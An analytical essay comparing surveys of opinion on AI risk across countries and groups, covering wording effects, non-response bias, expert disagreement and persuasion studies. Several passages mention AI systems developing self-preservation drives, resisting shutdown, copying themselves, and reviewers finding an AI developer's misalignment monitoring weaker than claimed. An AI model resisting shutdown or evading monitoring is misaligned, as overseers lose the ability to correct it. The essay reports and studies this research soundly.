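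Worldwide, people with internet access were also more optimistic about AI. In 2021, 44% of them expected it to mostly help, compared with 28% of people without access. The difference in expected harm was smaller (26% of people with access and 32% of those without), because people without access were more likely to say they didn't know.

Religion might explain part of the difference between the United States and Eastern Asia. In 2021, 25% of Americans who considered religion important in their daily lives expected AI to mostly help, compared with 43% of other Americans. Religion was important to 58% of Americans but 17% of people in Eastern Asia. If religion had been important to 17% of Americans, and each group had kept its views, the share of Americans expecting AI to mostly help would have been about 40% instead of 32%. The share in Eastern Asia was 57%, so by this calculation religion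 could account for at most about a third of the gap.

Explanations based on growth expectations and exposure to job loss are harder to test. Ipsos reports that excitement about AI seems tied to economic outlook. This is plausible for fast-growing Asian economies, but people who are optimistic about the economy may be optimistic about most things. Lloyd's Register Foundation suggests that people in countries that lead in AI expect to gain from it, while people in countries that import it mainly expect disruption. The United States doesn't fit this theory well, since it leads in AI but is among the most worried countries.

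The best evidence here on jobs comes from changes among young Americans. Gallup found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026, and Pew found that young adults' worry grew over the same period. A proper test across countries would compare concern with the share of jobs that AI could do, after accounting for trust and income. With only 25 or 30 countries, these related explanations would be hard to separate.

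### Hopeful publics and researchers' extinction estimates

Regional differences in optimism about AI's benefits seem to run in the same direction among the public and researchers. East Asian publics were more hopeful than Americans in every comparison above, and ESPAI respondents educated in Asia were slightly more hopeful than those educated in North America. The sizes of these differences can't be compared directly, because the first is a difference in shares of people and the second is a difference in probability.

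ESPAI's median extinction estimate was nevertheless higher among researchers educated in Asia. This can be consistent with a hopeful public, because whether people expect AI to mostly help depends on how they weigh all the possible outcomes, and extinction is only one of them. Suppose that everyone in one country gives AI a 70% chance of making life better, a 20% chance of making little difference and a 10% chance of causing extinction. Everyone in another country gives it a 35% chance of making life better, 60% of making it somewhat worse and 5% of causing extinction. People in the first country would answer "mostly help" and people in the second "mostly harm", although those in the first think extinction is twice as likely.

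The time frames also differ. The World Risk Poll asked about the next 20 years, Pew asked about AI's growing use in daily life, and ESPAI's main extinction question had no deadline. Someone could look forward to cheaper medicine in the 2030s and still fear much more capable systems later.

The two surveys also don't cover the same countries. ESPAI's Asian category includes China, which Pew did not survey, and the Indian and South Korean publics can't represent the public that researchers from China grew up among.

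A direct comparison would require asking people in several countries for the probability of the same AI catastrophe by the same date. Pollsters could start by adding ESPAI's extinction question to a survey in South Korea, India, Germany and the United States, ideally alongside Pew's question about concern. They could then see whether the least concerned publics give the lowest probabilities.

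## How question wording and non-response create apparent differences

Even if pollsters asked people in South Korea, India, Germany and the United States ESPAI's extinction question, they could record a national difference in opinion that doesn't exist. People in different countries might interpret the question differently, or worried people might be more willing to answer in some countries than in others. The same problems affect comparisons between researchers, employers and forecasters.

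Wording creates an apparent gap between groups when they answer different questions, as is usual in comparisons of two surveys, or when one group is more sensitive to the wording than the other. If everyone answers the same question and reacts to its wording in the same way, all groups' estimates rise or fall together, so the wording doesn't distort the comparison.

### Tasks and occupations

In the 2023 ESPAI, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI). It asked others the same question about every occupation (full automation of labour). An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do the first should also be able to do the second. Yet the forecast probability reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The gap was even wider in 2022, with dates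 of 2060 and 2164.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the question about occupations produced later dates than the question about tasks. Researchers asked about occupations first estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then tried to think of a job that would be among the last automated. This may have drawn their attention to obstacles. Also, only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, which could make its dates earlier. Giving the preliminary questions to a random half of the people asked about occupations would show how much those questions affect the estimates.

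If one survey had asked researchers in China about tasks and another had asked researchers in the United States about occupations, the results could have shown a 69-year gap between the two countries even if the researchers agreed completely.

Estimates also depend on the form in which respondents answer. AI Impacts gives half of its respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asks for the number of years until each. It gives the other half three future dates and asks for the probability by each. Both versions cover the same probability distribution, but respondents who supplied years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two sets of answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first ESPAI, reports effects of this kind in all its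 prediction questions and no clear guidance in earlier research on which version gives more accurate forecasts.

### Extinction with and without a cause

AI Impacts also randomly gave respondents different versions of its extinction question. The general version asks for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Another version asks for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it. This version is narrower, because people could also cause such a catastrophe by deliberately using AI they still control. A consistent person should therefore give it a probability no higher than the one they give the general version.

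The narrower version got higher answers, with a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, compared with 5% and 16.2% for the general version. Given the group sizes (661 and 1,321 people) and the wide spread of answers, chance would rarely produce a difference between means of more than about 2.2 points, so the 3.2-point difference is probably real. The medians were also 10% and 5% in 2022, although only about 150 people answered each version that year.

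A likely reason is that a stated cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, objected that it emphasises speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Specifying one would make the question clearer, but it wouldn't necessarily produce lower estimates.

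Other wording changes had little or no effect. Adding a 100-year deadline lowered the mean slightly, but the difference could be due to chance. AI Impacts also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave half the sample an extra example of such research, reducing bias in AI models. The two groups gave almost the same answers (p = 0.56).

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest known wording effect comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT. Williams, who wrote up some of the tournament's results with the institute, describes the respondents as college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

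According to AI Impacts, the institute also tried showing people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then asking for probabilities in the form "1 in X". The answers fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, which would take 2% to something like one in tens of millions.

The question's wording could affect answers in two ways. People asked for a percentage tend to think in whole numbers, so the smallest answer above zero that comes to mind is 1%. In the "1 in X" format, they can make a risk a thousand times smaller by adding three zeros. The lightning example also gives them a comparison. Anyone who thinks AI ending humanity is less likely than lightning killing a given person has to answer below 0.0003%.

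The experiment can't separate these mechanisms, because it changed the examples and the format together. A better design would have four groups: percentages and "1 in X", each with and without examples. A fifth group could see examples of common events, such as a 1-in-2 chance of a coin landing heads, to test whether people move their estimates towards the numbers they have just read.

Research suggests that the format itself has some effect on how people perceive risk. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone with a fixed level of worry might therefore give a smaller probability in the "1 in X" format. But this effect is unlikely to explain a factor of several hundred thousand. The paper also says that frequencies may be more useful than percentages for probabilities below 1%, but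 advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X. The lightning example prompts people to make that comparison, so the lower answers aren't obviously closer to what people believe.

Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' guide to the survey that ESPAI's 5% is unlikely to be a clumsy way of writing a tiny number. A researcher who believed the probability was 0.0001% but felt obliged to give a whole number would type 0 or 1. If 5% meant less than 1%, it would also be unclear what the many people who answered 10% or 50% meant. Grace adds that researchers who have thought a lot about AI's social effects have probably come across other small probabilities, yet they don't give lower estimates.

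These are good arguments, though nobody seems to have run the experiment on AI researchers. Confusion about small numbers could distort ESPAI's median much more than its mean. On the general extinction question, 53% of respondents answered below 10%. If every one of them really meant zero, the median would fall to zero, but the mean would stay above 10%.

Difficulty expressing small probabilities probably doesn't explain why AI experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters in the XPT. Superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities, but the experts could also give very low numbers, since their estimate for extinction from natural causes was as low as the superforecasters'.

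### Naming a risk and rating it

Asking people to name causes of extinction gives a different impression from asking them to rate the risk from AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, asked Americans and Dutch people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100, without giving them a list. About 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch named AI. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that cites these results, asked 1,452 British adults a similar question in summer 2024 and estimates that 9% of the British public would name AI.

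People mention AI more often when it is listed as a possible answer. In 2023, YouGov gave respondents a list of causes and let them choose up to three.

| Cause of extinction | Named without a list, Britain, 2024 | Chosen from a list, YouGov, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear weapons or war | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
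| AI | 9% | 17% |

Most people in the YouGov poll seem to have chosen two causes, while nearly everyone in the British survey named three. That should have made YouGov's percentages lower, as it did for climate change and pandemics, but its share for AI was almost twice as high. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible when they see it, or that they worry about looking silly if they bring it up.

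An earlier survey by the same organisation asked Americans for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The median answer was about 15%, although the most common was around 1%. So half of Americans gave AI a chance of about 15% or more in that survey, while about 7% named AI in the later one. These results are compatible, because someone can give AI 15% and still think three other causes are more likely. But each result alone gives a very different picture of American opinion.

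Even the two explicit probabilities from the public are far apart, at 15% in this survey and 2% in the Forecasting Research Institute's. Differences in the respondents' education and nationality, and in the survey dates, may explain some of the gap.

The type of question seems to matter more than the country. The gap between naming AI and choosing it from a list is eight points, while the American and Dutch shares differ by four. That four-point difference could be chance in small samples. With 300 people in each country, its margin of error would be nearly five points.

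When respondents can name only three risks, whether they name AI also depends on how much they worry about other risks. Rethink Priorities found that voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to name AI most often, and suggests this may be because few of them named climate change, which left them an answer for another risk. The same could happen between countries. If the Dutch worried less than Americans about nuclear war, more Dutch respondents might name AI, even if both publics thought AI equally dangerous.

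### The same question in different countries

Translation is the most obvious difficulty in comparing countries. The English word "concerned" can describe mild unease or serious worry. The Spanish *preocupado* is closer to "worried", so fewer people might say it describes them. Survey organisations often have a second translator put the question back into the original language. This catches mistakes, but it can miss a difference in strength, because *preocupado* may be translated back as "concerned".

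Even with a perfect translation, people differ in how they use the answer options. Some tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. Suppose half the people in each of two countries think AI is beneficial, but in one of them a fifth of the population agrees with everything. Agreement will be 60% in that country (20% who always agree, plus half of the other 80%) and 50% in the other. Pollsters can detect this by also asking about the opposite statement. If 60% also agree that AI is mostly harmful, some people must have agreed with both statements.

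The habit of agreeing with any statement might inflate some of the differences in Ipsos' surveys, but it can't plausibly explain the whole gap between the shares of respondents in China (83%) and the United States (39%) who agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. If Chinese and American opinion were really the same, about 72% of the Chinese respondents would have to be people who agree with anything.

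Some respondents favor the ends of a scale, and others avoid them. If respondents in one country favor the ends, more of them will say they are "very worried" even when their average level of worry is the same as elsewhere. A preference for the middle could affect Pew's comparison, in which 61% of South Koreans said they were equally concerned and excited. A crude check is to leave out everyone who chose the middle. Among the rest, 42% of South Koreans and 83% of Americans were more concerned than excited. This gap is slightly larger than the one among all respondents, so a preference for the middle option probably didn't create it.

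Researchers call a set of questions *measurement invariant* if it works in the same way in every group. A simple model of an answer is

**recorded answer = starting point + sensitivity × real concern + noise**

The starting point is the answer someone with no concern would give, and the sensitivity is how much the answer rises with each unit of concern. Researchers test for invariance in steps, checking first whether the questions measure the same underlying attitude in each country (configural invariance), then whether the sensitivities match (metric invariance), and finally whether the starting points match (scalar invariance). Comparing national averages requires all three. If real concern averages 5 in two countries, but people in one start a point lower on the scale, the survey averages will be 5 and 4.

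These tests need several questions about the same attitude. Pew's question about concern or excitement is a single item, so researchers can't use it alone to tell a difference in starting points from a difference in concern.

Pollsters can use anchoring vignettes to correct the answers themselves. They describe imaginary people and ask respondents to rate them on the same scale the respondents used for themselves. For example, Ana occasionally wonders whether a chatbot has given her bad advice, while Ben lies awake thinking that AI will take his job and endanger his children. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in the ratings should reflect how people use the scale.

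| Concern on a scale of 1 to 5 | Respondent in country A | Respondent in country B |
|---|---|---|
| Own concern | 4 | 3 |
| Ana's concern | 4 | 2 |
| Ben's concern | 5 | 3 |
| Position after correction | Same as Ana | Same as Ben |

The respondent in country A gives the higher number but is less concerned. Correcting everyone's answer in this way could shrink or even reverse a national gap.

The method assumes that people judge themselves by the same standard they apply to Ana and Ben, and that everyone understands the descriptions the same way. The second assumption is risky for questions about AI, because someone who has never used a chatbot may not understand Ana's worry.

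Numerical estimates avoid many of these problems, since 10% means the same in every language. But people can still differ in how readily they give small or large percentages. A pollster could check for this by asking everyone for the probability of events with known frequencies, such as death by lightning. These questions should come after the one about AI, because otherwise they might lower the AI estimates, as the examples may have done in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

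### Who answers ESPAI

About 17% of the people AI Impacts contacted took the 2022 survey, and 15% took the 2023 one. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. ESPAI's 2023 rate is therefore respectable for its size. But about 85% of the researchers who got the email that year did not respond, and their views could differ from those of the people who did.

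In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, up from 73% in 2022, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Non-response bias would therefore have to come mostly from people who answered no questions at all.

AI Impacts tried to keep people's opinions about AI risk from influencing whether they responded, so its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. By contrast, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people who had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who completed both surveys, the median risk estimate after the talk was 70%, though the talk itself may have raised that figure.

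To see whom the 2023 survey missed, the organisers looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. Grace and colleagues found that most of these traits were unrelated to respondents' expectations about when HLMI will arrive and how it will turn out. Women expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but made up only about a tenth of the sample.

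Some researchers, such as Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined the survey because of its questions. Dietterich told Scientific American that many were written "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some required people to assume that HLMI will be built. In Dietterich's view, the survey focuses on how much to worry instead of on careful analysis of each risk. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation out of a dislike of emails from strangers asking for more work. Mitchell suspected that the survey attracts junior researchers and people who are keen to have their voices heard.

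Grace replied in the same article that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. In the later AI Impacts guide, Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part and that some critics refuse to, but argues that both groups are too small to matter much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought little or very little about these effects, the median extinction estimate was still 5%.

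That last result is strong evidence that the 5% median did not come from a core of worried enthusiasts. It is weaker evidence about people like Dietterich, who have thought about the subject and reject the survey's approach. If such people refuse to take part, the survey will overstate how worried people who have thought a lot about the subject are, and the answers of those who have thought little about it can't be used to detect the error.

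In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Suppose some non-respondents declined because they thought the risk was negligible, and the rest would have answered as the respondents did. The median for respondents and non-respondents together would still be 5% if these sceptics made up 10% of non-respondents, but it would fall below 5% if they made up about 16%.

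In 2024, AI Impacts let people who declined its survey give a reason. Of the 12 who did, two (17%) cited consequences they expected from such research, including support for slowing AI down. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%. A large fall in the median would also require the sceptics to be almost unanimous, so it seems unlikely, though a modest bias is quite possible.

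### How equal response rates can hide a bias

Suppose 30% of a population would put the risk from AI at 20%, and the other 70% would put it at 2%. The population's mean estimate is 7.4% and its median is 2%. Now suppose that the more worried people are three times as likely as the others to reply to a survey.

| | Worried | Not worried | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 30% | 70% | 100% |
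| Risk estimate | 20% | 2% | Mean 7.4%, median 2% |
| Response rate | 30% | 10% | 16% |
| Share of responses | 56% | 44% | 100% |
| Survey result | 20% | 2% | Mean 12.1%, median 20% |

Worried people are a minority of those surveyed but a majority of those who responded, so the median is ten times too high. The mean is too high by 4.7 percentage points, or almost two-thirds. These errors arise even though every respondent understood the question and answered honestly, and the overall response rate of 16% is about the same as ESPAI's.

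The general rule for the mean is

**bias = covariance between response rate and estimate ÷ average response rate**

The covariance measures how much people who are more likely to respond also tend to give higher estimates. Here it is about 0.76 points, and dividing by 0.16 gives 4.7. A low response rate causes no bias if the covariance is zero, but otherwise it magnifies the bias. If sceptics were more likely to respond, the covariance would be negative and the survey's average estimate would be too low.

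Checking response rates by region, sex or employer doesn't solve the problem. For example, two regions could both have exactly the population described above. In the first, 30% of worried people and 10% of the others reply. In the second, 16% of both groups reply. The overall response rate is 16% in each region, so the sample looks balanced in a demographic check, but the median estimate among respondents is 20% in the first region and 2% in the second. Weighting can't correct this difference either, because each region already has the right number of respondents.

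Demographic checks can detect whether worried people respond more often only if the traits they measure are closely related to worry. Most of the traits measured in ESPAI are not, so imbalances in them are less of a concern, but the checks reveal little about this bias.

To test for non-response bias, organisers have to vary people's reasons for responding. AI Impacts suggests paying some researchers much more than the usual $50 and measuring the effect. If higher payments brought in people who wouldn't otherwise respond, and those people gave lower estimates of risk, the ordinary survey's results would be too pessimistic. The 2023 pilot may already provide some of this evidence, since the organisers offered payment to one random group and not to another. They later offered the money to the unpaid group too, so a comparison would have to use the answers that group gave before the offer.

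### Comparing these effects with the gaps between groups

Asking about occupations instead of tasks shifts timing estimates by 69 years, and asking for probabilities instead of years shifts them by 17. Both effects are larger than the 11-year regional gap. ESPAI assigned the wordings at random, so they don't bias its regional comparison, but comparing regions across surveys with different wordings would not work.

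The table ranks effects on risk estimates by odds ratio. The second row is the hypothetical example, so its rank depends on the assumed response rates.

| What differs | Medians | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Format and examples (the public) | 2%; roughly one in tens of millions | Hundreds of thousands |
| Who responds (worked example) | 20%; 2% | 12 |
| Employer (safety leaders; AI researchers) | 25%; 5% | 6 |
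| Region of study (Asia; Europe or North America) | 10%; 5% | 2 |
| Stated cause of extinction (loss of control; none) | 10%; 5% | 2 |
| Employer (industry; universities) | 5%; 5% | 1 |

Naming a cause in the question changes extinction estimates by at least as much as they differ between regions. The survey assigned wordings at random, so wording shouldn't create the regional gap unless people educated in Asia react to it differently, but non-response could. Suppose that 47% of researchers in every region would give extinction at least a 10% chance, the same share as in the whole sample. If 17% of these more worried researchers responded in one region, but only 15% of the others did, they would make up just over half of that region's respondents, and its median would rise from 5% to 10%. AI Impacts' checks couldn't detect such a small difference in response rates.

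Non-response could also hide a difference between universities and industry, especially because people in industry were much less likely to take part. It is a less likely explanation for the gap between safety leaders and AI researchers. Critics suspect that worried researchers are overrepresented among ESPAI respondents, and correcting for that would lower the researchers' estimates and widen the gap.

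## Whether differences in knowledge explain differences in estimates

Safety leaders gave a median extinction estimate of 25% and AI researchers one of 5%, and the estimates of experts and superforecasters are also far apart. Wording and non-response don't easily explain these gaps, but the groups may know different things. A safety researcher has probably read arguments that a computer vision specialist has never come across, and an employee of an AI company may have seen test results that outsiders haven't. If so, the gaps should shrink when people share what they know.

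### When sharing information should produce agreement

The game theorist Robert Aumann made this idea precise in 1976. Suppose two people have a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if neither had any private evidence, and both update by the rules of probability. Suppose also that their current estimates are common knowledge, so each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Aumann proved that the two estimates must then be equal, even if the two people never tell each other what their evidence is.

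This works because an estimate carries information about the evidence behind it. Suppose Mei and Tom both start at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Mei has private evidence that multiplies the odds by four, so Mei's estimate rises to 17.4%. Tom has unrelated evidence that halves the odds, so Tom's estimate falls to 2.6%. If each knows where the other started, each can work out from the other's estimate how much the other's evidence changed the odds. Both then multiply the original odds by two (4 × ½) and arrive at 9.5%.

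If Tom and Mei had started with different priors, sharing their evidence would not have brought them to the same estimate. Had Tom started at 0.1%, perhaps because humanity has survived every earlier technology, the same combined evidence would take Tom to 0.2% and Mei to 9.5%. Mei's odds would be about 53 times Tom's both before either had any evidence and after each had learned everything the other knows.

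A common prior is probably the condition that fails most badly for AI risk. In the XPT, worried and sceptical participants seem to have started from different views of how fragile civilisation is. People can also disagree about what a piece of evidence means. If Mei thinks a worrying test result quadruples the odds and Tom thinks it is irrelevant, showing it to both of them will push them apart. (In Aumann's framework, this too is a difference in priors.)

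The other conditions are also doubtful. ESPAI respondents gave a higher median for extinction through loss of control than for extinction through AI in general, so their answers as a group don't follow the rules of probability. And anyone who thinks the other side is biased will learn little from its estimates. Persistent disagreement about AI therefore doesn't prove that someone is being unreasonable. Still, discussion should largely remove disagreement that comes only from private information, but not disagreement that comes from priors.

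### Familiarity with the arguments

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* is the most detailed survey of what AI experts know about safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. Participants rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

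One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent agents tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. Only 21% of participants knew it well or fairly well. About 16% knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of the concept.

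Participants who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was -0.23, so familiarity with the concept accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The contrast was sharper for scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors). Among participants familiar with it, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

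Field also compared participants by role. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
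| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and people in industry gave similar answers, as they did in ESPAI. Safety researchers differed from both groups, but much more on whether people could switch off a misbehaving AI than on whether it would develop a drive to preserve itself. About half of all participants (51%) expected such drives to emerge, although most of them can't have known the technical term for the idea, so knowing the term is an imperfect measure of familiarity with the argument.

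The correlation may also be due almost entirely to safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and are worried about AI risk. They made up about 9% of the sample. If they scored 2.5 points higher than everyone else on the familiarity scale, and the scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, that alone would produce a correlation of about -0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among the other participants. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would show whether this is the explanation.

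ESPAI is a far larger survey but has a cruder measure, how much respondents had thought about smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought more gave a higher median probability of extinction (9%, compared with 5%). But on the question about the long-run outcomes of HLMI, both groups had the same median for "extremely bad" (5%), and those who had thought more had a higher median for "extremely good" (15%, compared with 10%). Respondents who had thought more seem to expect larger effects from AI, including good ones.

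Neither survey shows that learning about AI risk makes people more worried, since worried people have more reason to read about it. People can also pick up both the vocabulary and the worry from friends and colleagues, as may happen to a student who joins a group of safety researchers. And people who find the arguments weak will probably stop reading sooner than people who find them convincing, so those who have read the most will disproportionately be believers. Each of these would produce the same correlation between knowledge and worry. Separating them from an effect of learning requires giving people the arguments and seeing whether their estimates change.

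### What happens when people hear the arguments

Field tried this by randomly giving each participant one of four texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got that far in the survey, about 22 per text, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

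In 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran a larger test on the American public, described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered, read one of eleven arguments, and then gave a second estimate. In the main poll of 500 people, 65% kept the same estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If that means 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

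Much of the change in participants' estimates may have been noise. Grace and Young presented one of the eleven arguments as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity, but it was a dummy that claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. They also changed their estimates more often when they used a slider, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice.

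In an earlier round, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimates and seven raised them. So whether information raises or lowers people's estimates depends on which information they get, and "knowing more about AI risk" could mean knowing more of the arguments or more of the counterarguments.

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. The argument was that experts gave human extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%. A reader of the post suggested that participants moved towards that number. This would make sense, because the median participant had started at 11%, and someone at 11% who learns that experts say 5% has a good reason to become less worried. People in Aumann's theorem use each other's estimates in roughly the same way.

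The Harvard event produced larger changes. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and an author of the book under discussion, spoke for 13 minutes. The moderator, Greg Kestin, then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation with him, and the audience asked questions afterward. Kestin and Soares report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the mean estimate of the 89 people who answered both surveys rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 who changed their estimates, 29 raised them.

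| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, as expected if the event told them things the others already knew. But estimates had not differed by familiarity with the subject beforehand, so the event created a gap in estimates instead of closing one. By the end of the evening, people with less background tended to give higher estimates than people with more.

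The talk may have moved newcomers towards alarm because they heard a strong case for it without the objections that more experienced listeners already knew. They may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the poll was anonymous. A sceptical speaker might have moved them just as far the other way, but there was no comparison event to test this. The lack of a link between familiarity and worry before the event is also weak evidence about the wider population, because people who know little about AI risk are unlikely to attend such a talk unless the subject already worries them.

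The audience provides another small piece of evidence on institutions. The 25 people affiliated with a university didn't differ significantly from the other 64 in their initial estimates or in how much they changed their minds.

### A structured debate between people who disagree

An hour's talk can't convey everything a specialist knows. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a longer test with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned participants were experts on AI or AI risk, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The organisers wanted them to find their cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their minds.

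The concerned and sceptical groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Matthews (2024), who covered the project for Vox, explains that this meant extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which, for at least a million years, either the population stayed below one million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The concerned group's odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 208 times at the end.

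To find cruxes, participants proposed questions that would have an answer by 2030 and estimated how each possible answer would affect their forecast for 2100. FRI illustrates the calculation with a forecaster called Eve, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 3% and gives a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. If Eve would still say 3% after such an attack, the question is worthless as a crux for Eve. If Eve would go up to 10%, it is worth something. Eve would then have to go down to about 1.8% if no attack happened, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 3%:

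**0.15 × 10% + 0.85 × 1.8% ≈ 3%**

The same rule limits how much we can expect any crux to narrow a disagreement. Eve can't expect the answer to make her more worried on average, because then she should already be more worried. She can expect an opponent's estimate to move closer to hers only if the opponent gives the possible answers different probabilities than she does. So if two people give the same probabilities to events up to 2030, they shouldn't expect any question about those years to bring their estimates closer, however much they disagree about 2100.

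The participants looked for questions whose answers would narrow their disagreement. One of the best they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by about one percentage point, so most of their disagreement was not about anything they expected to observe this decade.

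The two groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time, and the median concerned participant gave 40%, so the concerned group's odds were only about 1.6 times the sceptics'. The sceptics accepted that AI could go badly wrong, but mainly doubted that it would do so this quickly and this completely.

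A study of a very different kind of debate suggests that the remaining disagreement is about how complex systems behave. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on discussions of AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the speakers' premises into definitions, facts, causes and morals. It traces their disagreement about existential risk mainly to causal premises, particularly whether people can design a complex system's behaviour or whether it emerges in ways nobody chose. Field found a similar division among AI experts, between those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Facts about today's AI systems are relevant to these beliefs, but reasonable people can reconcile the same facts with either view.

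The small changes in the FRI project could also mean that a few weeks of argument did not transmit knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as an engineer's sense of when a system is about to fail. If so, the project's results understate how much of the gap comes from knowledge. The same applies to the sceptics, whose experience of how often dramatic predictions fail is just as hard to convey.

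### Evidence that only some people can see

All participants in these studies could read the same published material, but people inside AI companies also have evidence that nobody else can see. METR's reviews of Anthropic in late 2026 give some idea of how much that matters.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low and broke its argument into eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affected their behaviour generally. METR's reviewers read the internal version of the report, while the public received a redacted one.

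In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

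In this case, access to the private evidence made the outside reviewers more worried about the monitoring, but it affected the reasons for METR's overall verdict more than the verdict itself. Someone who had read only the public version could have reached the same verdict and still have been too confident in the monitoring.

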